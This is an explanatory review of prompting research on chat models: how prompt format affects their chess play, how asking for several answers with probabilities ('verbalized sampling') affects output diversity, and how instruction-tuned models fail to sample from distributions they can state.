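Chat models can also play chess much better or worse depending on how the prompt presents the game. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a forum post from the winter 2023–24 cohort of a training program for AI safety researchers, tested this on gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers took about 6,000 games between people and about 800 involving Stockfish or OpenAI models, cut each game off at a random point, and asked the model for the next move.

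The model did markedly better at finding the best next move in games between players rated at least 1800 than in games between players rated below 1400. It may be adapting to the players' apparent skill, although strong players' games also contain different positions. Asking for strong play did little, since removing an instruction to play at 2000 Elo hardly changed the results. *ChessGPT* (2023) similarly found that the base and chat versions of a model trained specifically on chess both responded only weakly to ratings stated in the prompt.

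Other small changes to the prompt mattered much more. Among the prompts that almost always produced a properly written move, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5 percent to just over 25 percent. Ending the user's message with a reminder to output a move without commentary helped considerably. Adding three samples of the output format made results worse, possibly because one of them, "aRxd3#", is not valid notation.

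With a PGN prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made illegal moves only 0.1 percent of the time as White and 0.25 percent as Black. At a constant rate of 0.25 percent, a player would get through 40 moves without an illegal one in 90 percent of games, compared with only 13 percent at a rate of 5 percent.

The researchers also measured how much worse a model's move left the position than Stockfish's choice would have. On this measure, they couldn't confidently distinguish the best chat prompts from the completion model. But they compared only positions in which none of the models made an illegal move, which probably removed many of the hardest ones. The best prompts therefore appear to have recovered much of the ability to choose good moves in ordinary positions, but they remained far behind in producing legal moves.

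Splitting the game into alternating messages led to more illegal moves and worse legal ones. Fine-tuning gpt-3.5-turbo on each format did not remove this difference, and none of the fine-tuned versions played legal moves as consistently as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Testing only prompts that split up the game would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

An earlier forum post, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, describes a similar effect in a few full games from 2023. With an ordinary conversational prompt, ChatGPT could no longer find a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. With a special prompt followed by the complete game record in every new message, it won one game in 19 moves and beat Stockfish level 1 in 22. It still attempted illegal moves on move 33 against level 2 and move 20 against level 3.

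The special prompt changed both the instructions and the way the moves appeared, so these games can't show which change helped more. GPT-4 benefited less because it could already make legal moves for a long time without the prompt.

### Repeating the game before moving

Interest revived in November 2024, when the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight tested 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. *Rauno's Shortform* reports that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than any of the others. Dynomight gave OpenAI's models up to ten tries at a legal move and picked a legal move at random if all ten failed. A model that makes illegal moves a quarter of the time will almost always produce a legal one within ten tries, so a bad result under this rule mostly reflects weak moves.

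In a second post that month, Dynomight tried to improve GPT-4o's play by changing the prompt. Willison reports that two changes helped most:

- The first was to add three solved examples, each with a game so far and a valid next move.
- The second was to have the model repeat all the previous moves before giving its own, which Dynomight called "regurgitation".

With the second change, the reply to "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" might be "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", and the software takes only the last move. Willison says the examples gave "a huge boost" and that GPT-4o's results became almost as good as those of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. He gives no scores for either change, so readers can't calculate what share of the gap was closed.

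Repeating the game could help for two reasons. First, it turns the reply into a game record, so the text just before the model's own move looks like a PGN file rather than the start of an assistant's answer. This resembles a document prompt, except that the model writes the document's opening itself. Second, when the model processes the repeated moves, it can draw on the whole first copy, which may help it work out where the pieces are.

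Putting two copies of the game in the user's message would help tell these explanations apart. If GPT-4o then played just as well without repeating the game in its reply, the benefit would probably come from reading the game twice. If it played worse, the benefit would more likely come from having the record in its reply.

The solved examples given to GPT-4o included complete inputs and answers, so they probably specified the expected output more clearly than the bare samples of notation that made gpt-3.5-turbo worse.

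Listing the legal moves in the prompt also made play worse in Dynomight's tests. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) found the opposite in a separate comparison of prompts. There, a list of legal moves worked best when combined with an instruction to play as a grandmaster. A list should reduce illegal moves in any model that can copy from it, but it also makes the prompt look less like a game record, which could hurt a model that relies on predicting the next move in such records. The two tests differed in too many ways to show whether this explains the disagreement.

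### Which base model did the prompts recover?

Dynomight's results are good evidence that GPT-4o could play better chess than its usual replies suggested. They are weaker evidence that post-training had damaged its chess, because the comparison model was not a base model. Carlini describes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as instruction-tuned, and Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) notes that OpenAI puts it in the same class as InstructGPT, which was tuned on human feedback. So Slatton was wrong to call it a pure completion model, and his explanation is hard to defend. If a model can still play at 1800 Elo after this kind of training, the training does not necessarily destroy the skill.

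The model's success may owe more to how people used it, since it accepted a plain game record, while the chat models received the same game inside a conversation. The two kinds of model may also have had different training data. Dynomight considered this difference in data as well as three other possible explanations: instruction tuning destroys a skill that large base models have, architectural differences matter, and different kinds of training data compete with one another.

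GPT-4o was also a newer model, and its base version was never available for comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that the base version would have played at 2200 Elo, while the chat model played at 800 with the ordinary prompt and 1750 with the improved one. The improved prompt would have brought the chat model close to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, at 1800, but closed only 68 percent of the gap to its own base version. If the base version would have played at 1500 instead, the prompted chat model would be better than its base, perhaps because post-training had improved its chess. Dynomight's results don't rule out either case.

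Other model families are more useful here because their base versions are available. Rauno reports that Dynomight found no comparable gap between base and chat models outside OpenAI. If those base models were also poor at chess, their chat versions had little skill to lose.

However, the base models may have played badly because of their prompts. A commenter on Rauno's post pointed out that Dynomight had given them instructions instead of a plain game to continue. Dynomight also found that the open models played much worse when the prompt ended with a space. Carlini explains that this can happen because these models usually store a space together with the word after it, so a space at the end of a prompt breaks the text in an unusual place. A fair comparison would give each base model a clean PGN prompt and give its chat version the same prompt both with and without the chat template.

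It would also need to report illegal moves separately from weak ones. According to Rauno, the programmer Adam Karvonen found that GPT-4 lost many of its games against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because it proposed illegal moves. Those games are weak evidence of how well GPT-4 chose among legal moves. Allowing several tries, on the other hand, can overstate a model's reliability by hiding how often it gets the pieces' positions wrong.

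### Chess after reasoning models

The results from 2023 and 2024 mostly concern models that answered without reasoning first. In later tests, the biggest difference has been between such models and ones trained to reason at length. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 models play Black against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The models could ask to see the board and a list of legal moves. The table gives the outcomes for five of the models, with 30 games each.

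| | Failed to follow instructions | Lost by checkmate | Drew | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium effort) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| o3 (low effort) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 0% | 17% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 7% | 90% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 90% | 3% | 7% | 0% |

GPT-4o and the Qwen model both did badly, but for different reasons. GPT-4o never lost a game by failing to give a valid move or action, but it rarely checkmated even an opponent that played random moves. Its games averaged 195 half-moves, close to the limit of 200, so most of its draws probably came from reaching that limit. The Qwen model usually failed to give a valid move or action before its chess skill could affect the result.

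These results don't contradict Dynomight's. Kolasani and colleagues deliberately gave the models no record of earlier moves, so a model couldn't treat the game as a document to continue. Their estimate of about 758 Elo for o3 at low effort isn't directly comparable with Slatton's estimate of 1800, because it is based on games against a different engine and uses Chess.com's scale.

Newer reasoning models are much better at chess puzzles. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 solved 100 percent of puzzles about back-rank checkmate and 88 percent of puzzles about forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Gemini 3 Pro solved 92 and 88 percent, the chat version of GPT-5 solved 68 and 48 percent, and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 8 percent of each. All the scores are multiples of four, which suggests only 25 puzzles per type, but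 the largest differences are too big to be due to chance.

Even the strongest models still made some illegal moves in mid-2026, but getting a language model to play reasonable chess no longer depended on finding the right notation. Reasoning about which move to make is also a different skill from predicting the next move in a game record. To test whether post-training makes current models worse at predicting moves, researchers would have to turn off the models' reasoning and give them the game as plain text.

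## Asking for several answers with their probabilities

The prompts so far mostly change the text around a request for one answer. A user can also ask for several answers in one response. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) also have the model state a probability for each answer. The paper came out in October 2025 and was later accepted at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. They argue that the method recovers much of the base model's variety. Their results show a large gain over asking for one answer at a time, but asking for a plain list without probabilities produces most of that gain.

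### From one joke to five

An earlier version of *Verbalized Sampling* opens with an example in which five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same one, where the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. A single request for five jokes with their probabilities produced five different jokes, which the model gave probabilities of 0.18, 0.12, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07.

The standard prompt is a system message that instructs the model to generate five possible responses to each query, each with a text and a numeric probability, and to sample at random from the full distribution. The user's message doesn't change.

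If someone needs only one joke, the software can draw it at random from the five using the probabilities stated above. These add up to 0.62, so it would first divide each by 0.62, which gives the first joke a 29 percent chance and the last an 11 percent chance. It could instead give each joke a 20 percent chance. Someone who needs many jokes can keep all five.

The prompt can also ask for unusual answers, for example by requiring each probability to be below 0.10. When Zhang and colleagues lowered this threshold for Gemini 2.5 Flash, its answers became more varied. The threshold is only an instruction, and nothing checks whether the model would have given an answer less than 10 percent of the time.

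The table shows how the method compares with simpler requests when the goal is 30 jokes.

| Method | What the user asks for | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Single request | A joke, in a new conversation each time | 30 |
| Repeated request | A joke, then another joke in the same conversation | 30 |
| List prompt | Five jokes | 6 |
| Verbalized sampling | Five jokes with probabilities | 6 |
| With reasoning | Step-by-step thinking, then five jokes with probabilities | 6 |
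| Multi-turn | Five jokes with probabilities, then five more in the same conversation | 6 |

The model writes each joke in a list with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating itself. The five jokes are therefore not independent draws, unlike five separate samples from a base model. Longer lists give more variety, but Zhang and colleagues found that quality suffers if they get too long. The method is also wasteful when the user wants only one answer, because the model has to write five.

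### How raters could cause mode collapse

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the people who rate answers for preference training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward $r$ for an answer has two parts:

$$r = q + \alpha \log p.$$

The first part, $q$, is how good the answer really is. In the second, $p$ is the probability that the base model gives the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is, and $\alpha$ is how strongly raters favour typical text. (The paper adds a noise term, which cancels out.)

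As with InstructGPT, the optimum of preference training multiplies an answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drift. With the reward above, the answer's new probability $p^*$ is given by

$$p^* \propto p^{\gamma}\, e^{q/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If raters favour typical text at all, $\alpha$ is above zero and the power $\gamma$ is above 1. The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so it cancels. This leaves the base model's probabilities raised to the power $\gamma$, which makes likely answers even more likely.

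Suppose a base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the power is 3. Cubing these gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. With a power of 10, the first joke would come up more than 99 percent of the time. Sampling whole jokes at a temperature of 3 would exactly undo the cubing, but it would also bring back bad jokes that the reward had made rare.

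### Evidence that raters prefer typical text

Zhang and colleagues measured $\alpha$ on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

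These numbers refer to the average log-probability per token. With a weight of 0.57, an answer whose average is higher by 1 gets the higher rating about 64 percent of the time. A difference of 1 means that each of its tokens is about 2.7 times as likely on average. In a check on four other preference datasets, base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 54 to 62 percent of pairs. That check did not control for correctness, and in one of the datasets GPT-4 rated the answers instead of people.

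So raters do seem to favour typical text. But the HelpSteer result can't fully separate this preference from a preference for quality, because correctness is only part of what makes an answer good. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful than a clumsy one and more probable under a base model.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the HelpSteer estimate uses the average per token. For an answer of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. With $\beta$ at 0.02, as in InstructGPT, the power would be only about 1.14, roughly like lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.88. Karouzos and colleagues found that even a drop from 1.0 to 0.6 lowered the Olmo 3 base model's diversity score by just 11 percent. This calculation is rough because reward scales and penalties differ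 between training recipes, but it shows that a real preference for typical text may be too weak to cause severe collapse.

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 also never changes which of several equally good answers is most likely. No number from 1 to 30 is a better random choice than another, yet the most likely random number changed in 12 of Ansari's 15 pairs of base and chat models, which sharpening alone doesn't predict. The change may come from the different prompts or from SFT. Preference training usually starts from the SFT model, whose most likely answers may already differ from the base model's, but the formula leaves SFT out by treating the base model as the starting point.

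### What the stated probabilities mean

Zhang and colleagues also claim that asking for a distribution can recover the distribution the model learned in pretraining. This claim doesn't follow from raters' preference for typical text and needs separate assumptions.

The argument for this method starts with a hypothetical chat model that has collapsed completely and gives the same reply every time it sees a particular prompt. If a user asks for one joke, the model always tells the same one. If the user asks for five, it always writes the same list, so picking from the list at random gives each joke an equal chance. If the user also asks for each joke's probability, the list stays the same, but software can use the probabilities to draw jokes with unequal chances, which could match the base model's.

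The match is exact only if the list contains every possible answer and the model states the base model's probability for each one. The proof assumes both, so it shows that a list with probabilities can represent the base model's distribution, but not that a chat model will state the right probabilities. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model has to be accurate enough, and they show that small errors in the stated probabilities cause only small errors in the draws. But if a list contains only five US states, the other 45 cannot be drawn in that call.

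Plain lists are also less limited in practice than in the proof. Real models don't write the same list every time, so across many calls some answers can appear much more often than others, even if the model never states a probability. For example, California may appear in nearly every list and Delaware in only a few.

The main evidence for the claim comes from a test with US states. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet state probabilities for the states, averaged ten runs, and compared the result with how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. The KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match, was 0.12. Assuming natural logarithms, that is about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands on heads 73 percent of the time. When asked for one state at a time, the model mostly named a few,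 such as California and Texas.

This is a fairly close match, but the distribution of answers from Claude's base model might be different. RedPajama is a stand-in for training data that Anthropic has not published, and word counts predict a base model's answers imperfectly. A model might also get close by using facts about which states are large or famous, without access to the probabilities it learned in pretraining.

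For longer texts, the stated numbers can't be the base model's probabilities of the exact words. One sample output in the earlier version of *Verbalized Sampling* is a story about a bear who teaches school, with a stated probability of 0.12. Even if each token of a 100-token story had a probability of one half, the probability of the whole text would be less than one in $10^{30}$. The number might instead be an estimate of the chance of getting a story of that kind, but the prompt doesn't specify how similar stories must be to count as the same kind.

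Earlier researchers used a similar request to find out how sure a model is of a factual answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews this work. Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that models' stated confidence was mostly between 80 and 100 percent and usually a multiple of five. They also found that asking for several guesses with probabilities made the stated confidence more accurate. When Tian and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, asking for four candidate answers rather than one improved the match between confidence and accuracy on two sets of questions but worsened it on a third. Stated probabilities evidently carry some information, but they aren't reliable enough to accept without a check.

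### Poems, stories and jokes

The largest experiments in Zhang and colleagues' paper keep every answer, so their results don't depend on whether the probabilities are right. They used 100 prompts for each of three tasks: continuing a poem, writing a story from an opening, and telling a joke on a given topic. Each method produced 30 answers per prompt, and lists and verbalized sampling produced five per call. The diversity score works like Yun and colleagues' score for stories, but is given as a percentage. The table averages the scores over nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes.

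| Diversity score | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 11.4 | 22.3 | 30.0 |
| Repeated request | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| List prompt | 18.3 | 29.6 | 57.5 |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| With reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |
| Multi-turn | 23.2 | 36.0 | 62.8 |

Verbalized sampling's variety scores were 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as those of single requests. Asking for a plain list produced 66 percent of that gain for poems, 59 percent for stories and 85 percent for jokes. The instruction to state probabilities and sample at random seems to add some variety, but less than the full increase. Reasoning before a single answer hardly helped with poems or stories (scores of 12.2 and 23.2), so the extra variety in the reasoning version came from combining reasoning with a request for several answers.

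The score can stay high even when different calls return the same jokes. If all six calls returned the same five jokes, 360 of the 435 possible pairs would still consist of two different jokes, so the score would be 83 percent of what it would be for 30 distinct jokes that differed just as much from one another. Counting distinct jokes would reveal the repetition.

People also noticed the added variety. For each task, 30 raters compared pairs of outputs from the same method on the same topic and scored each pair from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The poems came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stories from DeepSeek-R1 and the jokes from Qwen3-235B.

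| Average rating | Single request | List prompt | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the list prompt did almost as well as verbalized sampling. Each average came from only 30 pairs, so the difference of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. The probabilities may have helped more with poems and stories, for which lists barely improved on single requests. But most pairs had only one rater, and when three people rated the same pairs, they agreed less about poems than about the other tasks.

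### The cost in quality

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality of all the outputs. The next table compares single requests with the standard version of verbalized sampling for six models.

| | Poem diversity | Poem quality | Story quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.4 → 14.8 | 61.1 → 56.5 | 50.1 → 43.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 → 15.2 | 68.6 → 63.7 | 59.7 → 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.0 → 17.2 | 55.4 → 51.6 | 60.0 → 57.0 |
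| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 → 28.2 | 65.6 → 65.0 | 65.8 → 65.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4 → 28.0 | 48.7 → 41.5 | 43.8 → 37.8 |
| o3 | 13.2 → 26.0 | 77.0 → 77.0 | 70.7 → 71.5 |

The smaller models lost quality, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 lost almost none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models benefit more, because weaker models have trouble writing several answers with probabilities in a fixed format. They report that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

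With the standard version, only the Gemini models show this pattern. On poems, GPT-4.1 gained less diversity than GPT-4.1-mini (4.6 points against 6.4) and lost slightly more quality. The reasoning version supports the claim better, since GPT-4.1 gained 15.0 points and GPT-4.1-mini only 6.6, but GPT-4.1's poem quality also fell further, to 60.5. The multi-turn version was the safest choice for GPT-4.1, with a small gain in diversity and a quality score of 69.6.

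Averaged over all nine models, poem quality fell only from 61.9 to 61.0, which supports the paper's statement that quality stays comparable. But the score that rose most, from 60.6 to 69.7, was for poems by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the judge. Without that model, the average fell by about two points. Average story quality fell by about three points with all nine models included.

### Variety after each stage of training

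Only one of the creative-writing experiments includes a base model. Zhang and colleagues compared poems from the base model Llama 3.1 70B with poems from Tulu 3 70B, a chat model built on it with released checkpoints from each stage of post-training. The base model scored 45.4 percent for diversity. With single requests, the chat model scored 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30 percent throughout post-training, about two thirds of the base model's score.

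The results only partly fit the theory about raters. DPO roughly halved the diversity score for single requests, as one would expect if preferences for typical text sharpen the distribution. But 71 percent of the total drop had already happened by the end of SFT, before training used any preferences between answers. SFT may also teach typical text if the people or models that write the example answers tend to be conventional, but the formula doesn't describe this.

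The flat line at about 30 percent is good evidence that DPO didn't erase the variety still available after SFT. A different prompt could still reach it. The remaining gap from the base model's 45.4 percent may be a loss that this prompt can't reverse, or some of it may be variety that came from bad base-model outputs.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) provides further evidence that verbalized sampling doesn't recover all of a base model's variety. The researchers replaced some layers of chat models with the corresponding layers from their base models, then gave the original and altered chat models the same verbalized sampling prompt, with questions that have many correct answers. In all three model families tested, the altered models gave more varied answers, and most of the answers were still correct.

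### Donations, factual lists and mathematics problems

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the method makes simulated people more realistic. They used records of conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate part of a small payment to Save the Children. GPT-4.1 played the persuader, and the model under test played the other person, using a description of the real participant. At each turn, the tested model wrote several possible replies, and the software picked one to continue the conversation.

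The simulated people tended to be agreeable when the model gave single replies, but with verbalized sampling they resisted more and sometimes changed their minds. In one conversation, a simulated person offered 10 cents and then decided to keep the full $2 for groceries. The distribution of donations also came closer to the real one, especially for larger models and reasoning models. GPT-4.1 matched a Llama 3.1 8B model that the researchers had trained on real replies. The simulated people still used more complex language than real people.

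Two ways of picking the reply worked best. In one, the model wrote five replies and the software drew one using the stated probabilities. In the other, the model decided how many replies to write and the software picked one at random, with equal chances. The second method ignores the stated probabilities, so realistic behaviour evidently doesn't require using them in the draw. The test included no base model, so it shows progress towards human behaviour rather than recovery of a lost skill.

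Another test used 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as naming a US state. Each method gave 100 answers per question, with 20 per call for the list-based methods. Verbalized sampling found more of the correct answers than single requests or plain lists did, and its answer frequencies were closer to those in RedPajama. Nearly all the answers were correct for every method. The researchers again counted the answers and did not use the stated probabilities.

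The added variety was also useful for making training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each method. The researchers then trained three smaller models on these problems, with solutions from another model. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8 percent before training. It fell to 30.6 percent after training on problems from single requests, but rose to 34.3 percent with plain lists, 36.1 percent with standard verbalized sampling and 37.5 percent with the multi-turn version.

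### When a plain list does as well

Liu, Xu and colleagues compared lists with and without probabilities more directly in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (April 2026), a study of how to collect as many good answers as possible. They left verbalized sampling out of their main experiments because they found it similar to or worse than a plain request to list all possible answers.

Their comparison covers Llama 8B and GPT-4o on two sets of questions. The simple questions have a fixed set of correct answers, such as the countries of North America, and the score is the percentage that the model finds. The open-ended questions include requests for jokes and book titles. A reward model rates each distinct answer to these questions, and the score is the total rating as a percentage of the maximum. The researchers put each kind of request in either the user's message or a system message. The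 system message that asks for probabilities closely follows Zhang and colleagues' wording, except that it asks for all possible responses rather than five. The table gives scores after 50 answers.

| | User message: list | User message: with probabilities | System message: list | System message: with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, simple | 88.6 | 89.8 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4o, simple | 89.8 | 84.3 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
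| Llama 8B, open-ended | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o, open-ended | 11.0 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

The wording and position of the request mattered far more than whether it asked for probabilities. In the user's message, adding probabilities made GPT-4o worse on both sets of questions and had mixed effects on Llama. In the system message, it made little difference or helped, most clearly for Llama on simple questions. But the plain list in the user's message beat the version closest to Zhang and colleagues' prompt in all four rows. For GPT-4o on simple questions, it led by about 21 points, and the gap between the user's message and the system message was just as large when neither prompt asked for probabilities.

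The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, most of the benefit comes from asking for several answers at once. They also measure different things. Liu and colleagues score a model on how many good answers it finds, regardless of how often it gives each one, so their test can't show whether stated probabilities help a model match a particular distribution. GPT-4o is also an older model, and Zhang and colleagues report the largest gains for more capable ones.

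Lists have drawbacks, with or without probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested 18 open models on prompts taken from real conversations with chatbots. With a model picked at random for each prompt, 50 answers written one at a time included 13.7 distinct ones on average. Taking the 50 answers from lists raised that to 27.8 but lowered the average quality rating from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. Later answers in a list also tended to be worse than earlier ones. On the open-ended questions, answers in lists were about a third as long as those written one at a time, so a list prompt may suit book titles better than stories.

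Small models can struggle to give several answers at once. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well models' random numbers follow a given distribution, found that asking for 10 or 35 numbers at once generally worked better than asking for one. For Llama 3.2 1B, however, lists made nearly every score worse, with the sharpest drop for lists of 35. The researchers suspect that the model repeated itself or drifted from valid values. They did not use longer lists because models kept skipping numbers or stopping early.

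## Stating a distribution and drawing from it

A model can be asked to state the odds for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, or to flip the coin. Stating the odds takes a single call and has a single right answer. To test flipping, the same prompt, with the odds in it, is sent to the model in 200 separate calls, and each reply must be either "heads" or "tails". About 140 of the replies should be heads, but no call has access to the others, so the model can't adjust later answers based on earlier ones, as it could if it wrote them all in one list. If it answers straight away, the right proportions can come only from the probabilities it gives to the two words.

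A model can state a distribution correctly but fail to draw from it. If it simulates 200 flips of a coin weighted toward heads and answers "heads" every time, each reply looks sensible, and the mistake appears only when someone looks at the replies together.

### What a perfect sampler would score

Total variation distance (TV) measures the size of the error. For this coin, it is the gap between the observed share of heads and 0.70, so 200 heads give a TV of 0.30.

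Even a perfect sampler doesn't score zero, because chance rarely produces exactly 140 heads. With $n$ draws and target probabilities $p_i$, its average TV is about

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sqrt{\frac{2\,p_i(1-p_i)}{\pi n}}.$$

With 200 draws, the noise floor of TV is 0.026 for the coin and 0.056 for a uniform choice among five options. With 20 draws, the five-way floor rises to 0.18. A model that reaches the noise floor has done as well as anyone could expect.

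The score for complete collapse also depends on the target. A model that always gives the most likely answer has a TV of 0.30 on the 70/30 coin but 0.80 on the five-way choice, so a TV of 0.30 is a total failure on the coin but a partial success on the five-way choice.

### Random numbers and games

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested the Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and four post-trained versions of each. One was Meta's chat model, Llama-Instruct. The other three came from the Tülu 3 recipe, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the final stage.

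Each model gave 1,500 valid answers to a request for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The chat models gave 7 far more often than any other number, and Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. The base models also gave 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. On a chi-squared measure, the chat models' answers were at least roughly ten times as far from uniform as those of their base models. Every 70-billion-parameter model gave less even answers than its smaller counterpart.

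The researchers then asked for ten random numbers in one reply. The table shows how uneven the numbers were for the larger models and the results of two games. The game scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| | Unevenness of numbers in lists | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.2 | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Llama-Instruct | 43.6 | −50.1 | −38.0 |
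| Tülu, after SFT | 21.8 | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, after DPO | 22.9 | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | 18.3 | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Uniform random player | | 0.0 | 71.4 |

Three of the four chat models outperform the base model in the first column, but they have not recovered its ability to draw independently. The chat models' lists most often contained no repeated number, while ten independent draws from eleven numbers avoid repeats only about once in 650 tries. Three repeats was the most common result for the base model, as it is for true random draws.

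A list without repeats will look even, because it uses ten of the eleven numbers once each. It is also easy to predict, since after nine different numbers only two remain for the last place. A test of random draws therefore has to check whether each answer depends on earlier ones, as well as how often each answer appears.

Predictable models did badly in the games because their opponent was a program that could see the probability of each possible next move and countered the most likely one. In rock-paper-scissors, it played the winning move against that choice, and in hide-and-seek, it searched the most likely of seven hiding places. The base model did best in both games at both model sizes, but much worse than a player choosing uniformly at random would. The full Tülu model wrote the most even lists but still lost heavily. Chat models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than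 after a loss. In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original and the chat models' poems more pleasant.

### Base and chat models with the same stated odds

A prompt that asks for a random number leaves the distribution partly up to the model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) instead specifies the probabilities in the prompt. The five targets were a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, a uniform choice among five options and two uneven five-way choices. Each model gave 200 separate answers per target. The table shows TV for the base model and then for the chat model.

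| | 70/30 | 50/20/10/10/10 | 40/10/0/10/40 | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.33 → 0.35 | 0.19 → 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.37 → 0.73 | 0.20 → 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.08 → 0.30 | 0.36 → 0.50 | 0.30 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.54 |

Qwen's chat version collapsed on all five targets, scoring what a model would get by always giving one of the most likely answers. Llama's chat version was the exception on the 70/30 choice, where its TV of 0.02 was as good as a perfect sampler's and better than its base model's, so a recovery prompt had nothing to restore. The base models were also poor at the uneven five-way choices, so matching them would still leave a large error.

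The base and chat models also had different prompts. The base prompt contained three solved examples in plain text, while the chat prompt put the request in a chat template without examples. A second experiment in the same paper removes this difference by using the base-style prompt for chat models too. This lowered TV for the chat version of Qwen from 0.540 to 0.459, compared with about 0.20 for the base model, so plain text and examples together closed about a quarter of the gap. For an OLMo 2 model after SFT, the same change closed almost none of the gap. TV fell only from 0.321 to 0.317, compared with 0.236 for the base model.

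That experiment was mainly about the effect of post-training on the weights. Jang and colleagues took the difference between a base model's weights and its chat version's, and added varying amounts of it to the base model. The error grew steadily with the amount added. Qwen's TV was 0.291 with half the difference and 0.519 with 125 percent, which was worse than the released chat model on the same prompt.

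Checkpoints from each stage of OLMo 2's training are also available. The model's average TV rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. SFT and DPO each account for a little over 40 percent of the total rise. Further training isn't harmful in itself, since a version of the Qwen base model with much more pretraining, mainly on code, scored 0.168, slightly better than the original's 0.203.

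### Ten prompts for GPT-4o

Jang and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt, testing ten versions on GPT-4o with the same five targets. Always giving the most likely answer would produce an average TV of 0.54.

| What the prompt contains or asks for | Average TV |
|---|---|
| A plain request for one draw | 0.52 |
| One draw, after a report of the model's uneven past answers | 0.47 |
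| One draw, after an apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| One draw, after a similar report about "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| One draw, with a warning about mode collapse | 0.52 |
| One draw, after 20 examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| One draw, after silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| One draw, by a stated sampling procedure | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
| The probabilities, from which software makes the draws | 0.03 |

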